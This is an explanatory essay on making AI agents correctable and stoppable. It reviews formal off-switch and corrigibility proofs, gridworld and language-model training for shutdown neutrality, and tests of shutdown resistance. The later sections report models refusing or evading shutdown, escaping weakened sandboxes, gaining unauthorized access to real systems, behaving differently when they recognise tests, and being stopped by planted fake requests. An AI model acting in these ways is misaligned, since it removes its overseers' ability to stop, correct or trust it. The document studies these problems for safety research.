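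This reason disappears if the robot is certain that the action is worth 2, because it then gains nothing by waiting. If the person makes a mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 1.8, so the robot acts at once. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot with a fallible supervisor must explicitly model its uncertainty about what the supervisor wants, or it won't reliably stay under their supervision. As *The Veto Variable* notes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warned that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes a robot that already tries to serve the person's interests, which Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a difficult open problem.

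In Nayebi's version, the agent and the person each see only part of the situation, and the agent can send messages. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that such private information can lead even a well-meaning agent to resist shutdown. Nayebi's agent waits simply because waiting itself earns points.

### Five scores in one sum

The agent gives each possible course of events five scores.

| Objective | Score | What it refers to |
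|---|---|---|
| Deference | U₁ = 1 if the agent waits for approval, −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off | The agent's decision |
| Access to the off switch | U₂ = minus the change in the probability that the switch works | The predicted state of the world |
| Truthfulness | U₃ = 1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | The agent's messages and the facts they describe |
| Low impact | U₄ = minus the average change in a set of other values, such as the ability to make electric cars | The predicted state of the world |
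| Task | U₅ = the task reward, between −B and B | The state of the world |

U₄ is a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the agent's beliefs instead of a known state. In the version of the paper Nayebi presented at a January 2026 workshop, both U₂ and U₄ compare the agent's move with doing nothing in that round.

The agent maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights get smaller from α₁ to α₅, and they must also satisfy three conditions:

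α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest impact penalty above zero that can occur. The weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet these conditions if B is 1 and c is 0.5.

Suppose the agent in the car factory wants to speed up the assembly line. For U₄, it tracks whether people can reach the switch and whether the factory can still make electric cars. Losing either option lowers U₄ by 0.5.

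| What the agent does | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | U₄ | U₅ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch and speeds up the line | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −12.5 |
| Waits, and gets approval with a lie | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Waits, and honestly gets approval to scrap the electric-car machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Waits, tells the truth, and the person switches it off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 15 |

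The agent prefers being switched off to lying, even though shutdown is the worst possible result for its task. This preference holds only because the task reward is limited. If the faster line were worth 20 instead of 1, the lie would bring a total of 24. In a talk on the paper, Nayebi makes the same objection to ordinary penalties, since an unlimited task reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

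Nayebi also proves that an agent with a single reward function can't meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every world where it can tamper with its reward. In these worlds, tampering replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one. But the weighted sum is also a single number, so the agent would gain by replacing it with a larger constant if it could, just as Holtman's agent might gain by attacking its core. To prevent this, Nayebi hard-wires the five objectives and, in the later version, counts a change to them as an impact under U₄. This helps as long as the gain from tampering doesn't exceed the penalty.

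### What the agent does in a single round

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, does not change the chance that the switch works, sends only true messages, and avoids any impact that U₄ penalizes. Among the policies that do all this, the optimal ones perform best on the task.

The proof takes a policy that breaks one of these rules and shows that a corrected policy scores higher. With the weights above, an agent that waits gets at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if everything else goes wrong, while an agent that acts alone gets at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better by at least 1. Neither figure depends on how the person responds, so the agent waits even for an irrational person, which the original off-switch game doesn't ensure.

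The drawback is that the agent asks before every action. The race car in Wendl and colleagues' experiment makes 60 decisions per second, too many for anyone to approve. Thorstad observes that technical solutions to the shutdown problem sometimes carry a high "safety tax", a loss of usefulness.

Deference doesn't guarantee good results either. In Nayebi's example, a person approves everything. If the action is worth −2 to them and shutdown is worth −1, the agent asks and then does the more harmful thing. Nayebi can guarantee that people come out no worse than zero on average only if shutdown is harmless on average and they switch the agent off whenever, given what they know, the action is worth less than shutdown.

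### A message that is probably true

The proof has a gap where it deals with truthfulness. It replaces every false sentence with a true one, but an agent that sees only part of the situation may not know which sentences are false.

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that a guard rail is in place. The person will approve the faster line if the agent says so, which is worth 1, and will otherwise switch it off, which is worth 0. Staying silent brings 10 + 6 + 0 = 16. Claiming the rail is in place brings 10 + 6 × (0.95 − 0.05) + 1 = 16.4 on average, so the agent makes the claim, which is false one time in 20. A larger α₃ raises the confidence the agent needs, but with any finite weight the agent will still make the claim without being certain.

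Designers could close this gap by allowing only messages about the agent's own observations, such as "my camera shows a rail". The agent can always check such a message against its input. Truthfulness would then be an internal property, but the person would have to decide whether to trust the camera.

Alternatively, designers could make the ranking absolute. Benavoli and colleagues argue that an agent has to value obeying a shutdown instruction on an infinitely larger scale than its task. They propose lexicographic utilities, which work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. An agent with such a ranking would never risk a false statement for the sake of its task.

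But lower objectives then count only when the higher ones are exactly equal. This works for deference, because all forms of waiting score exactly 1. Learned estimates of impact will almost never be equal, so the agent might give up its entire task to reduce a predicted impact from 0.30001 to 0.30000. In the later version, Nayebi suggests rounding the impact penalty to fixed steps or ignoring it below a threshold. This creates ties, but the agent then no longer distinguishes between some small impacts. Benavoli and colleagues add that an absolute priority for shutdown is hard to learn from people's choices, because whether they prefer shutdown depends on the instruction they have just given.

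### Measuring access or removing the motive

U₂ starts from a world predicate, "the switch works", but scores only the agent's belief about it. If the agent proposes moving a cabinet and doesn't realize that this will cut the switch's cable, U₂ is 0. The person may not realize it either and approve the move.

U₂ has an advantage over a list of forbidden acts. Hudson describes a gridworld where the agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and can press a button that disables such requests. If designers penalize the agent only for refusing a request, it takes a detour to press the button. U₂ would penalize the detour even if no one had listed the button, provided the agent's model predicts what the button does.

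Hudson's own solution removes the motive, as Holtman's does. The agent can refuse any request without penalty, so pressing the button would only waste time. Hudson then scores each move by its value if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The direct route still scores best, and the agent now accepts the request. However, people have to set up the channel so that disrupting it lowers the agent's score at least slightly, because otherwise the agent has no reason to leave it alone.

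Persuasion is harder to detect with Nayebi's scores. Nayebi relies on U₄ to block true but misleading statements that lead towards something irreversible. In the later version, one of the values U₄ protects is the highest probability with which people could bring about a shutdown within a given number of steps. If the agent talks someone out of pressing the switch, that person could still press it, so this value doesn't change. Lobbying with carefully selected facts would count as an impact only if it affected some other value on the list.

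### When the agent has to learn its objectives

Nayebi next considers an agent that has only learned estimates of its five scores and doesn't plan perfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the estimated sum for any course of events, and let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts alone, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

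(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the least the agent loses by acting alone, by lying and by having an avoidable impact. If each failure costs at least Δ and the agent loses at most ε on average, failures can't be more frequent than ε/Δ. (The paper measures ε_ctrl against the true objectives, which the agent doesn't have. If one measures it against the estimates instead, the bound still holds, and a factor of 2 is enough in place of 4.)

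With the weights above, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first bracket is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of a failure is at most 16 per cent. Even with perfect planning, the bound is below 100 per cent only if ε_model is less than 0.078, when the sum itself can range from −29 to 17.

The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a bound on the worst-case error. Suppose the estimate of U₁ is wrong by 2 in one situation out of a million and correct in all others. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but the weight of 10 turns the worst error into 20. An agent that searches for high scores may also steer towards that situation.

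### Ten rounds

The longer game has T rounds and a discount factor γ. The agent can start sub-agents with a command that copies the five objectives into them, so they defer to people by construction. Holtman's hobby club would not be covered, because the agent doesn't start it with this command. The probability of at least one failure over all the rounds is at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

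where C is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) for the three margins. The number ε₀ is a limit on what a failure now could gain the agent in later rounds:

ε₀ = 2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)/(1 − γ).

Without errors, the bound is zero, so an agent with exact objectives and perfect planning never fails. But the theorem requires every margin to be larger than ε₀, which holds only if γ is below 1/9. This is because Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄, while the sum in ε₀ is always larger than 4α₄, since the first three weights all exceed α₄. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, but overlooks that raising α₄ also forces up the weights above it. With γ at 1/9, a reward two rounds away is discounted to 1/81 of its value, so the agent hardly plans ahead.

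Nayebi emphasizes that the bound grows in proportion to the errors, but it also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ below 1/9, the last factor is over 435 million after ten rounds, whatever the weights are. For larger values of γ, Nayebi proposes clipping rewards to limit how much later rounds can contribute, but doesn't work out how to do this without also shrinking the margins. Even if someone solved that problem for γ = 0.99, the last factor would be about 171 after 100 rounds and 2.3 million after 1,000.

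Two other parts of the theorem offer little reassurance. Nayebi represents people's gradual loss of control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if no failure occurs, the bound on the probability that the meter gets close to 1 is about 95 per cent after ten rounds. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds holds only if the task goes as well as possible in every round and the errors are zero.

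### The first action

When the agent is switched on, its estimates may be random and ε_model may be 10 or more. The single-round bound is then above 100, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

The agent can still defer from its first action, because U₁ depends only on the agent's own move and engineers can write it by hand. This requires a slightly larger α₁ than Nayebi's conditions do, because Nayebi assumes the agent knows that waiting leaves the switch intact, whereas an untrained agent might predict the opposite. Suppose engineers raise α₁ from 10 to 14 and keep each learned score within its range. Waiting then scores at least 14 − 7 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −5, and acting alone scores at most −14 + 6 + 1 = −7. An agent that plans one round at a time will therefore always wait for approval, regardless of what it has learned.

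This internal property is as exact as Holtman's S2, and it may be more useful around a vase because a person who can see the vase can refuse a dangerous move.

The ranking can't do the same for access to the switch and low impact. Like the penalty for a broken vase, their scores depend on the agent's predictions, and a higher weight doesn't make those predictions more accurate.

### No test for every agent

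An attacker might overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety properties.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly for all programs. For any program, we can build an agent that runs it step by step and disables its own off switch only if the program stops. A perfect safety test could tell whether each such agent will ever misbehave, so it could also tell whether any program will ever stop, which Turing showed is impossible.

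This result rules out a universal test for agents that somebody may have changed in any way. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. Holtman's proof of S2 is unaffected because it covers one design whose decision rule is known.

Nayebi therefore limits the question to a fixed number of steps. A tester runs the agent many times in a simulator, counts the runs with a violation, and adds random noise to protect private data. The procedure is fast and reveals only whether the agent passed. But an agent passes if its estimated violation rate is below one quarter, while the paper defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within those steps. An agent that disables its switch in one run out of ten would usually pass.

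A stricter threshold would help, but testers would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. They would also miss an agent that waits until the test is over to commit a violation, so Nayebi recommends repeating the audits.

In the first version, Nayebi suggests how developers could add the five scores to current language models, for example by measuring deference as the probability that the model produces a token that makes it stop. In the later version, Nayebi cautions that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for such models. If deference is itself a learned estimate, it no longer holds exactly from the first action. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) warns that an AI system that learns its objectives through imperfect training may only appear to follow them, and may do something else in untested situations.

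## Language-model agents, whose decision procedure is learned

Holtman's and Nayebi's proofs start from a decision rule that engineers write down. A language-model agent instead learns its decision rule through a training procedure that developers write. To give such an agent an internal property, developers have to train it in and then test whether the agent has learned it.

### What developers still write by hand

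A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a harness, an ordinary program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. The model's choice of command depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights.

Holtman could prove S2 because the designers write the formula that joins the model of the terminal to the model of everything else. A language model has no separate part for the terminal and no line of code that compares plans. Developers could train one with Holtman's container reward function, including the balancing term, but the reward would only shape the weights during training and play no part in later decisions.

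The harness is still handwritten, so developers can prove things about it. For example, the property that it carries out no command after a valid stop order can hold exactly from the moment it is switched on. But the model could still use earlier commands to make a stop order less likely. To rule that out, developers need to know something about how the model chooses its commands.

### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

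In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of a press, not what happens after it.

Suppose an agent in the car factory will make 250 cars if it keeps running and 60 if people press the button. It expects a press with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it interferes and 0.9 if it encourages people to press. On average, it would make 155, 231 and 79 cars respectively, so it interferes. The theorem doesn't require the agent to count cars or maximize an average. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and that it doesn't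 mind manipulating the button as such. An agent that prefers to keep running will then reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be off will reliably try to cause one.

An agent without either preference would leave the button alone, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack both. If an agent values the two outcomes equally, adding one car to either side breaks the tie. According to the third theorem, patient agents will sacrifice something now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice. Holtman's balancing term avoids this by recalculating the compensation at every change, which restores the tie.

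Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. A request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to manipulating the button. The objection fairly limits what the theorem shows, but developers would also have to train the agent to respect people's wishes.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

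Thornley proposes training agents whose lack of preference survives such small improvements. The agent should have preferences between many courses of events of equal length, but none between courses of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. In the factory, such an agent would always choose 70 cars in six steps over 60 in six steps, but would choose at random between either of these and 250 cars in 25 steps.

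It would be bad if an agent chose at random whether to resist shutdown. But outside simple test worlds, an action rarely fixes how long the agent will run and only makes some lengths more likely. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Thornley, a member of the team, that in such cases, under further conditions, the agent treats the probabilities of the different lengths as fixed.

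Suppose people are equally likely to shut the factory agent down after 6 steps, when it will have made 60 cars, or after 25, when it will have made 250. The agent could distract them, which would reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent but mean making 2 fewer cars in either case. An ordinary agent would do this because it raises the average from 155 cars to 229. The neutral agent ignores the change in probability, compares 60 + 250 = 310 with 58 + 248 = 306, and doesn't distract them. It prepares for both an early and a late shutdown, whereas Holtman's agent plans as if its payload will never change.

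To train this behaviour, Cullen and colleagues place the agent in the same small gridworld 32 times in a row, without letting it remember earlier rounds. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

D · c/m, where D is λ to the power of a − (i − 1)/k.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, removes the advantage of a longer run. If the best coin is worth 2 in the short run and 4 in the long one, collecting it earns D in either case. An agent that always chooses the long run earns a reward that falls from 1 in the first round to 0.20 in the last, for a total of 15.9. An agent that chooses between the two lengths with equal probability each round earns a total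 of 32.7 on average. The best strategy is therefore to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

The team trained agents with two standard algorithms and tested them in 200 new gridworlds. The agents collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they chose. With one algorithm, they collected 11 per cent more than ordinary agents, and with the other, 18 per cent more. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means that both lengths are equally likely. An agent that chooses one length 78 per cent of the time would score 0.76.

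In a later version of the work, the team trained two small language models on 2,048 written scenarios. It then tested them on 500 new scenarios of the same kind and 500 of a different kind in which the model could give something up to make a late shutdown more likely.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
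| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of scenarios where paying is the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row shows that the models learned almost exactly what the training rewarded. The second row matters more because the training scenarios contained no such choice. The probability of paying roughly halved, which is encouraging, but the models still pay 23 or 30 per cent of the time, so they have a tendency not to pay rather than a property that holds in every case. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every length of run.

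A neutral agent can also be less useful. Thorstad points out that it takes the longer run only half the time, however many coins that run offers. Cullen and colleagues accept this, because an agent that always chose the longer run might also resist shutdown. Hudson argues that very unlikely run lengths can also dominate the agent's choice. Suppose the factory agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of running for 6 steps and a 0.1 per cent chance of running for 25. One plan makes 60 cars if the run is short and 250 if it is long, while another makes 10 and 320. The first makes about 60 cars on average and the second about 10. But if the agent weighs both lengths equally, it compares the totals, 310 and 330, and picks the second.

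### Scoring every move as if the agent had refused

Hudson's own method, which adds a small bonus for accepting an update, can be written as a new reward function. Each move has two parts, an ordinary action a and a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives meanwhile. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the long-term value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses. The new rewards are

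R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ,

where δ is the bonus. The agent maximizes only the reward for the current move. The future still counts, because Q includes it.

Suppose a task is worth 32, disabling the off switch costs 2, and people are going to ask the agent to stop. With a bonus of 8, the four possible moves have these values:

| Move | Original goal | New goal |
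|---|---|---|
| Do the task and refuse to stop | 32 | 32 |
| Do the task and agree to stop | 0 | 40 |
| Disable the switch and refuse to stop | 30 | 30 |
| Disable the switch and agree to stop | 30 | 38 |

The new goal keeps the ranking that the original goal gives the two actions when the agent refuses, but makes agreeing the better choice. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. To show that performance doesn't suffer, Hudson also assumes that the world responds the same way to an agent with either goal, except in whether an update succeeds.

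Both rewards use the same estimate of Q, so an error in it cancels out. If engineers wrote a rule that picks the move with the highest reward, the agent would accept every update from the moment it was turned on, even if its estimates were random. But an untrained agent might wrongly expect to gain 20 by disabling the switch. It would then disable the switch, though it would still accept any request that got through.

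In Hudson's experiments, one part of a neural network estimates Q and another learns to choose moves, so the agent has no such rule and must learn even to accept a shutdown. The first experiment uses the gridworld with the shutdown tile, which sends a legitimate request 90 per cent of the time. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. The agent with the new goal accepted a shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one version of the world and 92 per cent in another, and never refused one. The ordinary agent refused in 78 and 86 per cent of runs, respectively.

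A third agent could not refuse these requests, and in 63 and 80 per cent of runs it pressed the button that disables them. So an agent built to obey can be harder to stop than one that is free to refuse.

In the second experiment, the agent picks fruit and receives an update to its goal if it picks unripe fruit under supervision. The agent with Hudson's goal accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent given a large bonus for updates accepted them almost as often when fruit was plentiful, but in only 74 per cent of cases when it was scarce. The agent that couldn't refuse updates picked far less supervised fruit.

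These are small gridworlds, and Hudson suggests testing language models as a next step. The extension to sub-agents assumes that designers know which actions create agents that resist updates. An agent that accepts every update may still cause permanent damage before anyone sends one, or do work so far beyond human understanding that nobody knows what to correct.

### Counting refusals to stop

Developers mostly judge language-model agents by counting what they do in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.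 Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Unclear instructions may therefore have caused at least some of the resistance.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, built a broader test that can use any record of an agent at work. They cut the record off at some point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or check whether the request carries the operator's digital signature. They ran the test 63,000 times on seven models, using records of software repairs, command-line tasks and conversations with real developers.

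With the signature check, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the repair tests, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of the developer conversations. The researchers also tested the models without the check, and then planted a fake request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. The correct response to the fake request is to carry on working. The table shows the command-line tasks.

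| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

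Gemini let almost anyone stop it, but it would look very safe if evaluators counted only how often it stopped when asked. Evaluators can easily detect that an agent stopped, but they also need to know whether it stopped for the right person, which the signature check lets them test.

In developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures, or about 0.9 per cent of all tests, came from models that confirmed a request was genuine and still didn't stop. Models often gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi responded to a warning about its token budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements don't establish the model's motive. On the repair and command-line tasks, most models that failed to comply simply issued another command, so a monitor that detects only explicit refusals would miss these failures.

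### Counting escapes from a sandbox

Another common test checks whether an agent stays inside its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. For the test, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

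This is a large improvement in behaviour that has affected people outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

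The 3.1 per cent rate depends on the scenarios the testers chose and on how they weakened the sandbox, so it doesn't estimate how often the model will leave a sandbox in ordinary use. It also counts a harmless file the same as a stolen password. Even a rate of zero would be weak evidence about other conditions. Fable 5 almost never failed to stop in 3,000 command-line tests with the signature check, but it failed in 23 per cent of tests without it. The 3,000 tests were also variations on only 50 tasks and six requests, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would.

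A count can also miss events. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

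### When the model recognizes a test

Test results may not carry over to ordinary use if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic measures this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of a behavioural test, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treats the situation as a test and that this affects a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

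cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changes as a result. The 43 per cent comes from other tests than the sandbox figure, so nobody can use it to correct the 3.1 per cent. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may be underestimating the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A model that takes more risks when it believes it is in a simulation may then harm real people. Anthropic therefore wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are in a test, which is an internal property like the one about the name on the package.

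### Checking by inspection

If researchers could read the decision rule from a model's weights, they wouldn't have to infer it from tests. Anthropic's interpretability team changed its goals in December 2026 and now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to achieve.

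Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These tools examine the network while it processes a particular input. They can reveal things that the model's output doesn't, such as that the model has recognized a test. But a statement like "the model will never act to prevent its own shutdown" covers every input, including those nobody has tried. To confirm it by inspection, researchers would need to know how the network selects actions in general, which requires the kind of account that has proven so difficult to produce. A monitor is more like a sensor inside the compute core, which can detect a warning sign at a given moment but can also miss one.

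### Does safety lie in staying correctable?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that tests of current behaviour miss something more basic. An agent that can modify itself, including how it learns, might keep passing its tests while corrections have less and less effect on it. They call an agent teachable if, after any modification its developers allow, it can still absorb new human information and apply it beyond the specific examples it was given.

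An agent might learn from both task rewards and human corrections. If it gradually reduces the weight it gives to corrections, it will keep getting better at its task, and people may not notice the change until they need to correct something.

When people send a new payload in Holtman's factory, it completely replaces the old one, and the handwritten rule uses it at the next step. But a language model has to learn from a correction, and it may learn only to avoid the examples it has seen. Indifference to updates, which Thornley and Hudson try to train into agents, doesn't guarantee that an update will have the intended effect.

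The experiment in the paper gives the argument little support. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a simple classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same corrections. Accuracy before the corrections was almost identical, at 0.917 and 0.915. The corrections improved accuracy on new examples by 0.0050 in the first version and 0.0044 in the second, but the reported spreads, 0.0039 and 0.0033, are several times the difference between these gains. Neither classifier decided how to modify itself, so the experiment also doesn't show that an agent would choose to become harder to correct.

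The argument also does not establish the claim in the paper's title. A robot can be perfectly teachable and still break a vase before anyone corrects it, and a thief can teach it as easily as its owner. Wang and colleagues themselves say that an agent must behave acceptably now and remain correctable later.

Teachability is also hard to verify. One proposed test is to give the agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its choices or internal representations change. The test is useful because an agent that fails it clearly has a problem, but like the shutdown tests, it covers only the cases somebody tried.

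For agents that rewrite themselves, Wang and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any modification that would make the agent too hard to correct. Engineers can write the gate by hand and prove that it applies this rule, even though its measurements may be wrong. The agent must not be able to edit the gate, so the developers have to protect the computer that runs the gate, as Holtman does with the compute core.
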